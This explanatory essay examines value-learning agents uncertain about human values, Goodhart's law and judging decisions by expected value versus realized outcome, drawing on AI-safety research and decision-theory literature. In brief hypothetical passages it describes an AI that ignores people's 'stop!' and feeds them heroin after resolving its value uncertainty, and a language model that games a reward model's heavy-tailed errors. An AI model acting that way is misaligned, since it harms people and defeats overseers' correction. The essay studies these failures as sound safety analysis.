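# Judging value-learning agents by expected value or by realized outcome

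## The agent, its prior over values and two ways to score its choice

In value learning, designers give an artificial agent a set of candidate goals, rather than one fixed final goal, and a rule for judging from evidence which candidate is likely to be right. They do this because people cannot write down exactly what they value, and a capable agent that pursues a slightly wrong description can do a great deal of harm. An agent that allows for several descriptions seems safer, but it often has to act before the evidence has settled which one is correct. Its choice may then be the best one given its uncertainty and still be disastrous under the correct values. Researchers dispute whether such a case is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of measures to fail once people optimize them, or a reasonable gamble that turned out badly.

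### An agent that is unsure what people value

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, introduced the value learner as an alternative to reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximize a reward signal. Dewey argued that because maximizing reward is not a human goal, a highly intelligent reward maximizer would often act in ways that conflict with people's goals. A value learner instead maximizes a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. At the start, the agent does not know which utility function to maximize, and its designers tell it only what would count as evidence. The agent holds a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, given its interactions so far, according to a passage from Dewey quoted in *Value learning*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong.

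Each candidate in the pool is a value hypothesis. The agent's prior over values is the set of probabilities it gives these hypotheses when it chooses. "Prior" here means prior to the choice, so evidence may already have shaped these probabilities, and many papers therefore call them a posterior. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) has his model agents update moral and factual knowledge alike by Bayes's rule, which raises the probability of hypotheses that made the evidence likely.

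*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes one way such probabilities can arise. Alice, an engineer, writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target. She expects grass and dirt, so she rewards quick arrival and discourages driving on the grass. Then the robot meets lava, which Alice never considered. A robot that takes her function literally may drive into it. The robot in the paper instead treats her function as evidence about what she wanted. It gives a candidate for the true reward more probability the better Alice's function performs, by that candidate's standard, in the environments she designed it for. Those environments contained no lava, so a candidate that punishes lava and one that ignores it explain her choice equally well, and the robot stays undecided between them. It then plans cautiously and avoids ground whose value it cannot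 judge. This caution is a separate part of the design, since an expected-utility maximizer with the same uncertainty would take the route with the best average value across the candidates.

A related line of work, dating from 2016, adds a human to the problem. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes assistance games, in which a robot helps a human whose objective it does not know and treats the human's behaviour as evidence of that objective. The human reaching for the off-switch is also evidence, and can give the robot a reason to leave the switch alone. The robot still chooses by Dewey's rule. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) analyses a version in which the machine forms probabilities from human preference data and takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

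An agent with an explicit prior over values is a theoretical model. Researchers have built small versions, such as Alice's robot in a grid world, but the model does not describe today's language models. Developers train language models on text and then on feedback about their answers, which does not give them a list of utility functions with a probability for each. The theoretical model is appealing because the agent's whole decision problem fits in a small table.

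### Three hypotheses and three plans

Dewey's agent looks ahead over complete futures. As *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post on his paper, explains, the agent weighs each future by the chance of bringing it about, and values that future with the probabilities over utility functions that it would hold if the future came to pass. Suppose now that the agent knows exactly what each plan will bring about, and that it will learn nothing more about values before the plan becomes irreversible. Only the uncertainty about values is left, and the expected value of a plan *a* is

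EV(a) = p1 × U1(a) + p2 × U2(a) + p3 × U3(a),

where U1, U2 and U3 are the hypotheses and p1, p2 and p3 their probabilities. The weighted sum on the right is the mixture, and it is a utility function in its own right. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) states the equivalence for robots: maximizing expected reward over a distribution of reward functions amounts to planning with their mean. An observer who saw only the choice of plan could not tell an uncertain agent that has finished learning from an agent that was certain of the mixture all along.

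To make the invented payoffs below concrete, suppose the hypotheses differ over wild nature. Under U1, only human welfare counts. Under U2, human welfare counts, with extra weight for the worst off. Under U3, wild ecosystems have great value of their own. Plan A turns nearly all wild land to human use, plan B develops some land and restores some, and plan C leaves everything as it is.

| Plan | U1 (weight 0.6) | U2 (weight 0.3) | U3 (weight 0.1) | Expected value |
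|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, radical | 100 | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| B, balanced | 35 | 35 | 30 | 34.5 |
| C, status quo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is 60 + 30 − 50 = 40 for plan A and 21 + 10.5 + 3 = 34.5 for plan B, so the agent picks A. U* is the true utility function, the one that determines how good or bad the result really is. If U* is U3, the result has a utility of −500.

The weight of 0.1 on U3 means that one point gained under U1 makes up for six points lost under U3. It does not reserve a tenth of the outcome for U3. The choice is also close, because the two plans tie when U3's weight is about 0.109. At a weight of 0.11, plan B would have scored higher.

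The expected values are meaningful only if the three hypotheses are on a common scale, because utility functions have no natural unit. Doubling every payoff under U3, for example, would lower plan A's expected value to −10 and raise plan B's to 37.5. Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, treats this as a serious problem for real mixtures, because the agent will direct its effort towards a hypothesis under which very high scores are easy to reach. He proposes rescaling all the hypotheses before mixing them, but concedes that every standard way of doing so introduces some distortion. The table assumes that the hypotheses have already been rescaled.

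### Goodhart's law and the dispute of 2018 and 2019

Writing on British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) notes that the name "Goodhart's law" now often covers the broader idea that optimizing a proxy can lead to bad outcomes. A proxy is whatever an agent optimizes in place of the true utility. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, the true reward function is too complex for anyone to codify, so the agent optimizes an approximation of it.

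Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, are stricter. For them a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between the goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four variants, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate with some of the everyday cases used here:

- Regressional: whoever selects for a high proxy score also selects for the error in the proxy, as a coach does who recruits basketball players by height alone.
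- Extremal: very high proxy scores occur in conditions unlike those in which anyone observed the proxy and the goal going together.
- Causal: the proxy goes with the goal but does not produce it, so raising the proxy achieves nothing, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the proxy, as in the story of the bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras.

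Many proposals for avoiding Goodhart effects give up expected-utility maximization. Armstrong thought this premature. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), he imagined an agent with 1,000 units to divide among 1,005 variables. People care about five known variables and 100 of the others, but the agent does not know which 100. An agent that maximizes the average of the five known variables puts 200 units into each and neglects the rest, which is the classic Goodhart problem.

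Armstrong then built what the agent knows into its utility function. When the target is the average of all 105 variables that matter, the agent puts some resources into the unknown ones, but almost none into a "stiff" group that takes forty times as many resources to raise. When the target is the lowest of the 105, on the view that losing any one thing people care about is ruinous, the agent becomes far more conservative. With around forty stiff variables, it has to protect almost everything. The agent is equally ignorant in both versions, and its behaviour changes because of the added information about the shape of human values. The example therefore supports Armstrong's claim only where designers have such information to add.

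Armstrong (2019) went further in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, published in April of that year. It describes a robot that crosses a room. Its designers penalize it for running over a baby, so it spares the baby but crushes the vases. Armstrong's solution is to have the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people value. From other examples, the robot estimates that about one object in six matters, with a penalty of 10 points for crushing each one that does. It then chooses a route that takes nine turns and crushes two unknown objects, for an expected score of about −12.3. Armstrong concluded that no Goodhart problem remains if designers account properly for all their uncertainty, although he thought some human uncertainty would likely escape any model the agent could hold. His robot is a milder version of the agent in the table, because the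 route it estimated to be best scores −29 if both objects turn out to matter.

Abram Demski had earlier shared part of this position. In *Embedded Agency*, he and Garrabrant called regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat, using Bayesian estimates, but warned about the assumptions involved. He withdrew the claim on 3 June 2019 in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Demski, 2019). Replying to Armstrong, he argued that a weighted mixture of imperfect candidates is itself an imperfect candidate, and that the Bayesian defence depends on realizability.

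Realizability is the assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Embedded World-Models* defines it for beliefs about the world as the prior giving the true environment nonzero probability. Without it, an agent's probabilities may oscillate forever or fail to match the frequencies it observes. For values, the assumption is that U* is one of the value hypotheses. Armstrong accepted, in the comments under Demski's post, that his argument needs this assumption. He proposed to make it true by definition. A specified procedure would construct a utility function from observations of people, and its output would be defined as the desired utility. The set of hypotheses would be large enough to contain every possible output.

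Other critics doubt that there is any U* to include. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on Isaiah Berlin's view that some values are incommensurable, so that no single scale can rank them. An agent that spreads its probability over utility functions can represent uncertainty about which one people have, but not the possibility that they have none. The table sets both worries aside by assuming that a true utility function exists and that the agent gave it a weight of 0.1. These assumptions make the case as favourable to Armstrong as it can be while the outcome is still a disaster.

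Another objection is that the agent should have asked about the true reward. Rohin Shah, commenting on *When Goodharting is optimal*, pointed out that an agent that can still gather information about the true reward almost always does worse if it just optimizes the expected reward. Armstrong agreed, but he and Demski were arguing about an agent that has learned all it can, like the one in the table. Investigation has diminishing returns, as Demski noted in the comments, and the remaining hypotheses may differ in ways that no evidence available to the agent can settle.

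### Two scores for one choice

Ex ante evaluation judges an action by its expected value given the information available at the time of choice. By that standard, plan A scores 40, plan B 34.5 and plan C 0, so A is the right choice whatever happens next. Ex post evaluation judges an action by the value it realized under U*. If U* is U1 or U2, A is still the best plan. If U* is U3, A scores −500, while B would have scored 30 and C 0, so A is the worst of the three. By the agent's own probabilities, the two evaluations therefore have a 90% chance of agreeing that A is best.

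Both terms have another use in this literature. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong uses "ex ante" to mean before anyone knows which hypothesis will get which probability. In the table, the probabilities are known from the start, and "ex ante" means before anyone knows which hypothesis is true.

Regret measures how far a choice falls short when judged ex post. The regret of an action under a hypothesis is the value of the best available action under that hypothesis minus the value of the action taken. Plan A is the best available action under U1 and U2, so it has no regret under either, but it has a regret of 530 under U3, where plan B would have brought 30. Plan B has a regret of 65 under both U1 and U2 and none under U3. The agent can calculate all of these regrets before it acts, but it cannot know which will apply.

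The same holds for the loss itself. The agent optimized the mixture, which gave plan A a score of 40, while the true score was −500. On the loose usage, any harm from optimizing something other than U* falls under Goodhart's law, so this loss does too. But the agent had already counted the −500 at a tenth of its size, which lowered plan A's score from 90 to 40.

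## What counts as a Goodhart failure

If U3 is true, plan A brings 540 points less than the agent forecast. Whether this shortfall counts as a Goodhart failure depends on the definition. Some writers consider whether forecasts are too high on average, others how much harm the optimization did, and others whether the search for a high score caused the harm.

### Forecasts that are too high on average

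Decision analysts estimate the value of each of a client's options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the client should expect to be disappointed even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its error is zero on average. An option is more likely to be ranked first if its value was overestimated, so the highest estimate tends to be too high.

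The proof is short. Write e for the estimated value of an option and t for its true value. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is truly best. Then e(a) is at least as high as e(b), and t(a) is at most as high as t(b), so

e(a) − t(a) ≥ e(b) − t(b).

The true values alone determine which option is b, so b is not selected for its error and the right-hand side averages zero. The left-hand side, which is the client's disappointment, therefore averages zero or more, and more than zero whenever errors sometimes push a different option to the top.

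The size of the disappointment depends on how many options there are and how much they differ. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a textbook calculation for options that are all worth zero, with estimation errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The option with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by about 0.85 on average when there are three options, and by about 2 when there are thirty. When the options truly differ, the best one often has the highest estimate, and the disappointment shrinks. Smith and Winkler acknowledged in a 2007 correction that it shrinks more slowly than their original paper claimed. With three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time.

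Suppose an agent estimates the values of three options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. The true values and the errors are all drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is the sum of a true value and an error, so its variance is 1 + 1 = 2 and its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of three standard normal draws averages about 0.85, so the highest estimate averages 1.41 × 0.85, or about 1.20. True values and errors contribute equally to the variance of the estimates, so on average half of the highest estimate is error and the chosen option is worth about 0.60.

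That is half the estimate, but still better than the 0 that a random pick would bring. In the blog post *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Gelman (2026) stresses that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and does not mean that the optimizer is making bad decisions. A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* adds that when some options are better than others, people who optimize will be disappointed but do better on average than people who do not.

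Smith and Winkler's proposed remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence. The analyst starts with a prior distribution over the true values, applies Bayes's rule to the estimates, and ranks the options by their posterior means. An option's posterior mean is the average of its true value given all the estimates. In the worked case, it is half the option's estimate. The winner's posterior mean then averages 0.60, the same as its average true value.

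The *AISC team report* (2023), by a team at the AI Safety Camp research programme, explains why the remedy also works for an agent that is unsure of its utility function. Once the agent has seen the evidence, it knows which action has the highest posterior mean, and that mean is by definition the action's average true value given the evidence. This holds for any evidence the agent might see, so it also holds on average. A raw estimate lacks this property. It is unbiased for any given set of true values, but the agent does not know those values when it chooses. The team adds that the chosen action might still perform poorly, although the agent could not have chosen better with what it knew.

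The correction lowers the forecasts but doesn't change the choice when all the estimates are equally reliable, as in the worked case. It can change the choice when some estimates are much noisier than others. In *Goodhart's Curse*, Yudkowsky imagines five actions that gain $10 each, whose estimates have a standard error of $2, and five that lose $20 each, whose estimates have a standard error of $100. The highest of the five noisy estimates averages about $96, so an agent that picks the highest uncorrected estimate will choose a losing action about nine times out of ten. If the agent instead knows how noisy each estimate is and starts from a normal prior with a mean of −$5 and a standard deviation of $15, which match the ten true values, a noisy estimate of $96 shrinks to about −$3, a reliable estimate of $12 hardly changes, and the agent picks a good action.

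Plan A is not a Goodhart failure by the standard of predictable disappointment. The agent forecasts 40. The plan brings 60 more than that if U1 or U2 is true, and 540 less if U3 is true. Weighted by their probabilities, these differences are 0.9 × 60 = 54 and 0.1 × 540 = 54, so they cancel out. Muehlhauser defines the "true" expected value of an option as the figure one would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. By that definition, the agent's estimate contains no error, because the payoffs and weights give 40. This assumes that the weights are right. If the evidence had warranted a weight of 0.2 on U3, plan A's expected value would have been −20 and the forecast 60 points too high.

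An agent that optimized only U1, the most likely hypothesis, would also choose plan A. It would forecast 100, but the plan averages 40 under the weights in the table, so this agent's disappointment is predictable. Both agents choose the same plan and, if U3 is true, cause the same disaster, but only the agent that ignored U2 and U3 fails the test, because the test applies to forecasts.

In the discussion under *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, a reader asked why an overestimate matters if the option with the highest score is still the best one. One reply was that a bias can change the ranking. If options that score above 0.99 are worth 0.5 on average, an option that scores 0.989 is the better choice. Another reply was that an agent also uses scores to make other decisions, such as whether to pay to keep a group of options open. An agent that overrates the best option in the group will pay too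 much.

### Losses measured by the true utility

People who talk about Goodhart's law usually mean something worse than an inflated forecast. Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which maximizing the proxy differs from maximizing the true utility, from a strong form, in which maximizing the proxy scores lower on the true utility than following some default course of action. His example is a nail factory whose proxy is the number of straight pieces of metal it produces. As a powerful agent gains control of the world's metal, the number of pieces keeps rising while the number of real nails falls.

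Armstrong then used the strong form as information for the agent. If the agent knows only that its proxy contains some error, and that errors in opposite directions are equally likely, the errors cancel out and it maximizes the proxy as if it were exact. If it also knows that the strong form holds, it knows that the proxy overstates the benefit of leaving the default by more than the apparent gain. This rules out many candidates for the true utility, so the agent no longer just maximizes the proxy. A commenter objected that the agent has learned only that one policy is bad, and may move to a very different one that exploits the proxy in another way.

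If plan C is the default and U3 is true, plan A is a Goodhart failure in the strong sense, because it brings −500 and the default brings 0. In this small example, U3 is the only hypothesis under which plan C beats plan A, so an agent given Armstrong's extra information, that the strong form holds, would know that U3 is true and would switch to plan B.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study a more extreme failure. Developers often train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, a second model trained on human ratings. A penalty keeps the language model's behaviour close to that of the base model it started from. The score is the true utility plus an error. Catastrophic Goodhart occurs when the score becomes arbitrarily high while the true utility is no better than the base model's.

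This can happen when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are more common than they would be under, for example, a normal distribution. The language model can then produce outputs with enormous positive errors a tiny fraction of the time. Its average score rises a great deal, but its behaviour hardly changes, so it incurs almost no penalty and its outputs are on average about as useful as before. If instead the errors and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and the true utility has no upper limit, the true utility grows without bound as developers relax the penalty. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) likewise prove that the law depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure.

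Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 strings written by a chat model, and also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The evidence mostly suggested light tails. They caution that errors are probably not independent of true utility in practice, and that future reward models could have heavier tails.

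Heavy tails are less dangerous to an agent that accounts for them. The *AISC team report* gives examples where some actions have far noisier scores than others. In these examples, the expected true value peaks at moderate scores and falls towards the average at very high ones. An agent that ranks actions by posterior mean would therefore pass over the actions with the highest scores.

Plan A fits only part of the definition of catastrophic Goodhart. If U3 is true, the plan is worse than the status quo, but further optimization cannot raise its score of 40.

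*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) provides measures that suit a single choice. The paper builds on a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the world has several features that matter, resources are limited, and the proxy includes only some of them. Maximizing such a proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, because the optimizer can raise the proxy by lowering an omitted feature and spending the freed resources on an included one.

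In Neth's example, the features are happiness, x, and beauty, y, and neither can fall below zero. True utility is x + y, and resources allow any combination for which 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best combination splits the resources equally, so 2^x = 2^y = 10. Then x and y are each about 3.32, and true utility is about 6.64. Maximizing a proxy that counts only happiness pushes y down to 0. Then 2^x = 19, so x and true utility are both about 4.25.

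Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the true utility of the best feasible state minus that of the state that maximizes the proxy. Here it is about 2.4. Actual proxy loss uses the starting state in place of the best state. If the world starts at (3, 3), with a true utility of 6, the actual loss is 1.75. If it starts at (2, 2), with a true utility of 4, the actual loss is −0.25, so maximizing the proxy raises true utility, even though the final state is the same in both cases.

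For the agent with three plans, ideal proxy loss is the same quantity as regret, and actual proxy loss compares the chosen plan with plan C. Although the agent chose plan A, the same subtractions are possible for the other plans:

| Plan | Ideal loss if U1 or U2 is true | Ideal loss if U3 is true | Actual loss if U1 or U2 is true | Actual loss if U3 is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, radical | 0 | 530 | −100 | 500 |
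| B, balanced | 65 | 0 | −35 | −30 |
| C, status quo | 100 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

If U3 is true, plan A fails by both measures, with losses of 530 and 500. But no plan has zero ideal loss under every hypothesis. Actual loss separates the plans better, because plan B beats the status quo under all three hypotheses and plan A does not.

But Neth's model does not explain why plan A goes wrong. His theorem is about features that the proxy leaves out, and the mixture includes every feature, even if it gives wild ecosystems only a tenth of the value they have under U3. Neth mentions proxies that give the right features the wrong weights, but treats them as a separate kind that his model does not directly cover. He also sets uncertainty aside for most of the paper.

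### Losses that the search causes

Armstrong's and Neth's comparisons don't depend on how a loss came about. On a causal definition, a loss is a Goodhart failure only if the search for a high score produced it. Manheim and Garrabrant give a causal definition, in which optimization makes the statistical link between goal and proxy collapse. What Yudkowsky calls Goodhart's curse, a combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse, is also causal. An agent that optimizes a proxy in effect seeks out places where the proxy exceeds the true value, and the more options it searches, the more of these places it can find.

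Selecting for error does not always do harm. In the worked case with normal errors, going from three options to thirty raises the average disappointment from 0.60 to about 1.44, but it raises the true value of the chosen option by the same amount, because merit and error contribute equally to a high estimate. Yudkowsky acknowledges that picking the highest proxy score is still the best way to get a high true value when proxy and goal are related in this way, and that no one has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. A causal definition must therefore require both that true value was lost and that the search caused the loss by selecting for error.

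An agent that had considered only plans B and C would have chosen B. If U3 is true, the wider search caused plan A's loss and left the agent 530 points worse off than it would have been with plan B. If U1 or U2 is true, finding plan A left it 65 points better off. Weighted by probability, the gain is 58.5 points and the loss is 53, so the wider search was worth 5.5 points on average, which is the margin by which plan A beats plan B.

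It is harder to say whether the search selected for error, because the answer depends on whether one assumes U3 is true or averages over every hypothesis the agent considered possible. If U3 is true, the mixture's score is 540 points too high for plan A, 4.5 too high for plan B and accurate for plan C. The agent picked the most overrated plan and would have rejected it had the score been accurate, which looks just like Goodhart's curse. If U1 is true, plan A's score is 60 points too low, and the agent picked the most underrated plan. Averaged over the hypotheses, the error in every plan's score is zero, and a high score does not suggest that a plan is overrated.

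Averaging fits Yudkowsky's account better, because he describes what a search tends to find, and a single bad case does not establish a tendency. But holding U3 fixed reveals a danger that Demski stressed in the discussion under *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. An agent that optimizes a mixture hard can do better by sacrificing one plausible hypothesis entirely for the others. He noted that an even split between a utility function that values paperclips and one that values staples creates no real pressure to satisfy both. With more plans to choose from, the agent in the table might well find others that sacrifice what only U3 values. People who cared about those things would have reason to say that the search was working against them, even if every weight was correct.

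The two ways of judging agree when the agent's beliefs about values are mistaken. The Bayesian remedy assumes a perfect prior, as Yudkowsky points out, and a wide search is likely to find any large flaws in an imperfect one. He imagines designers who define human values in terms of the human brain. While the AI knows little about brains, it is uncertain about values and pays attention when people object. Later it scans a brain, resolves its uncertainty, and finds that feeding people heroin best satisfies the definition. It then no longer treats a shout of "stop!" as evidence about what it should do. This is a Goodhart failure on every definition discussed so far, because the AI's forecast is far too high by human standards, people are worse off, and the search found a flaw in the designers' definition.

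### Whether the term should imply a fault

Predictable disappointment does point to a fault, because someone could have corrected the forecast in advance with information already available. This matters to anyone who budgets from the forecast. But the fault may lie only in the forecast, as in the worked case, where correcting it doesn't change the choice.

Measures of outcome are more useful for deciding what to do about a proxy. Neth uses ideal proxy loss to decide whether to find and maximize the true utility, which is worth doing if it means giving up less than the loss. When that is not possible, he suggests optimizing a proxy until things start to get worse and then stopping, and he notes that Karwowski and colleagues propose a similar early-stopping strategy. He grants that it is often hard to tell whether true utility is falling. The strategy would not help with plan A in any case,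 because the plan is irreversible.

An agent can have a positive loss on these measures without having chosen badly. Every plan in the table has an ideal loss under at least one hypothesis, so if ideal loss implied a fault, the agent could be at fault whichever plan it chose. It could rule out an actual loss by always keeping the status quo, but would then have a 90% chance of forgoing 100 points.

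The causal definition matters most to designers because the right remedy depends on the cause. Yudkowsky suggests "mild optimization", in which the agent does not push for the highest possible score, as one way to counter Goodhart's curse. A crude example is an agent that chooses at random between plans A and B. It would cut the chance of disaster from 10% to 5%, but its expected value would fall from 40 to 37.25. If the weights are wrong in a way that makes plan A look too good, the milder agent may do better even on average. If the weights are right, it gives up expected value in return for lower risk. Whether that is a good trade is a separate question from whether the agent made an error.

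Calling something a Goodhart failure usually suggests that someone trusted a measure too much. That is a fair criticism of the agent that optimized U1 alone, since it ignored hypotheses it had reason to take seriously. To criticize the agent that optimized the mixture in the same way, we would need a further argument, either that its weights were wrong or that maximizing expected value is the wrong rule when so much is at stake. It is clearer to use the term for a kind of loss and argue about blame separately. If U3 is true, Plan A can then be a Goodhart failure in Armstrong's strong sense without having been a bad decision.

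## Judging decisions and judging outcomes

A good decision can have a bad outcome. The philosopher Antoine Arnauld complained in 1662 that people censure whoever causes harm by chance, even someone who acted as wisely as the foreseeable circumstances allowed. The decision analyst Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that every real decision is a bet, and that its quality depends on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes both men and reports five experiments on how well people outside decision analysis distinguish the quality of a decision from its outcome.

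### Outcome bias

In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The students read two versions of this case, with other cases in between. The operation succeeds in one version, and the man dies in the other. On average, the students rated the physician's decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when it failed, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Across all seven pairs of cases that differed only in their outcome, the average gap was 0.70 points.

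The instructions asked students to rate the thinking behind each decision, and most seem to have agreed that the outcome shouldn't affect their rating. Baron and Hershey asked eight of them afterwards whether they should take outcomes into account. Seven said no, but as a group those seven had rated decisions that turned out well more highly. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had favoured the successful decisions.

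A student might suspect that the physician knew something the description left out. Baron and Hershey therefore turned to gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where nobody can have inside knowledge. A man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble 7.5 on average when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They also rated taking the $200 lower when the gamble would have paid $300 than when it would have paid nothing, at 9.3 compared with 15.1.

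In the last experiment, the better decision had the worse outcome. Each of 111 students imagined a partner who draws a card from one of two decks and wins them $20 each if it is red. One deck is half red, and the other has an unknown mix of red and black. In one version, the partner draws from the unknown deck first and then switches. A red card is a reason to stay with the unknown deck and a black card is a reason to leave it, so switching after a loss is a better decision than switching after a win. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose for them and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

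People can also have good reasons to take outcomes into account. Baron and Hershey point out that someone who doesn't know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably treat a disaster as a sign of carelessness, and that people can learn from an outcome about the odds in similar decisions later. These reasons hardly applied in their experiments on medical decisions and roulette gambles, because the students had all the relevant information that the decision-maker had.

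In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 participants, each of whom read about only one outcome. Participants rated the decision to operate 1.78 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. Because every participant learned an outcome, the study cannot show how much of the gap came from rewarding success and how much from penalizing failure.

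Only 44 participants said they probably or definitely should not consider the outcome, and even they rated successes higher than failures (1.71 against 0.96). Most of the others thought the outcome should count. Calling their ratings biased assumes that a decision's quality depends only on what the decision-maker could have known. The experiments do not establish that assumption, and some moral philosophers reject a similar one about right and wrong.

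### The drug case and the miners case

In a 1991 case by Frank Jackson, quoted in Mason's *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness* (2013), a physician called Jill must choose among three drugs for her patient John, who has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. One drug will very likely relieve the complaint but not completely cure it. One of the others will cure him and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Almost all commentators agree that she should prescribe the safe drug. Suppose, using invented numbers, that partial relief is worth 90, a complete cure 100 and death −1,000. If the two risky drugs are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected value of (100 − 1,000) / 2 = −450.

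The miners case has the same structure. Kolodny and MacFarlane take it in *Ifs and Oughts* (2010) from Derek Parfit, who credited Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980). Floodwater threatens ten miners, who are all in one of two shafts, and the rescuers do not know which. The rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft, and blocking it sends all the water into the other. If they block neither, both shafts half fill and the lowest miner drowns. The table gives the number of survivors, and the average if the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft.

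| Action | Miners in first shaft | Miners in second shaft | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block first shaft | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block second shaft | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

In both cases, the people choosing know that the sensible choice is not the one that would turn out best. One of the risky drugs would do more for John than the safe one, and blocking the correct shaft would save the tenth miner too. The instruction "Do whatever will turn out best" is therefore useless to Jill and the rescuers, because they cannot tell which action that is. If they guessed, they would have an even chance of killing the people they are trying to help.

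The philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that the right action is the one with the best actual results, answered the general worry about ignorance by arguing that people can be justified in calling an action right if it is probably the best. Kolodny and MacFarlane reply that this does not help the rescuers, who are certain that blocking neither shaft is not the best. They also doubt Moore's answer in other cases. A driver who speeds through a blind country crossroads will very probably meet no other car, so speeding will very probably turn out best, but it is still wrong. If the worst that could happen were a splash from a mud puddle, speeding might be fine at the same odds. Following the philosopher Allan Gibbard, they conclude that the driver needs to know how much better or worse each outcome is, not just which is best.

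In *The Case of the Miners*, Andrić (2013) asks whether people would revise their verdict once they knew where the miners were. If the rescuers guess, block a shaft and save all ten, Andrić thinks that they still acted wrongly, because they took an irresponsible risk, and that bystanders should blame them. He contrasts them with Oedipus, who killed his father and married his mother while trying to avoid doing so. Oedipus acted on the best evidence he had, but when he learned the facts, he judged that he had acted wrongly. Andrić accepts both verdicts and leaves the tension unresolved.

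The two cases are good evidence for judging choices ex ante, but weaker evidence for maximizing expected value. Jill and the rescuers would make the same choices under maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Mason leaves open which rule is right, and suggests that maximin may sometimes be more appropriate, for example when the risks fall disproportionately on one person or group. The two rules would lead to different choices if the rescuers became 95% sure that the miners were in the first shaft. To maximize expected value, they would block that shaft, which would save 9.5 miners on average but carry a 5% chance that all ten drown. Under maximin, they would still block neither shaft.

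### Making rightness depend on actual results

Consequentialists hold that whether an action is right depends on how good its consequences are. Actual-result consequentialists, such as Moore, judge an action by the consequences it really has, while expected-result consequentialists, such as Jackson, judge it by its expected value. Mason calls the two sides objectivists and prospectivists.

Zimmerman (2006) considers a third view, that people ought to do whatever they believe will have the best actual results. He rejects both this and the actual-result view, and defends a version of the expected-result view. In later work, according to Mason, he objects to the third view partly because it implies that even severely misguided people act rightly as long as they do what they think best.

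Objectivists have not abandoned their view in response to Jill's case. Fred Feldman discussed a similar case and concluded that the doctor ought to prescribe whichever drug would actually be best. He also argues that consequentialists who worry that their theory is impractical should not turn to expected utility, because it does not solve that problem.

Mason agrees that a need for guidance does not settle the matter, and adapts an example from Holly Smith. Suppose one treatment will most likely cost John a foot, while one of two others will cure him and the other will kill him. A more reasonable doctor could work out from the evidence which is which, but Jill cannot. She knows that one of the two risky treatments is best by the expected-result standard, which in Mason's version depends on what a reasonable person would believe, but in a clear sense she should not gamble on either. So an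 agent may be unable to follow the expected-result standard, just as Jill could not follow the actual-result standard in Jackson's case. Mason prefers the expected-result view for a different reason, arguing that morality itself requires people to take risk into account when they rank their options.

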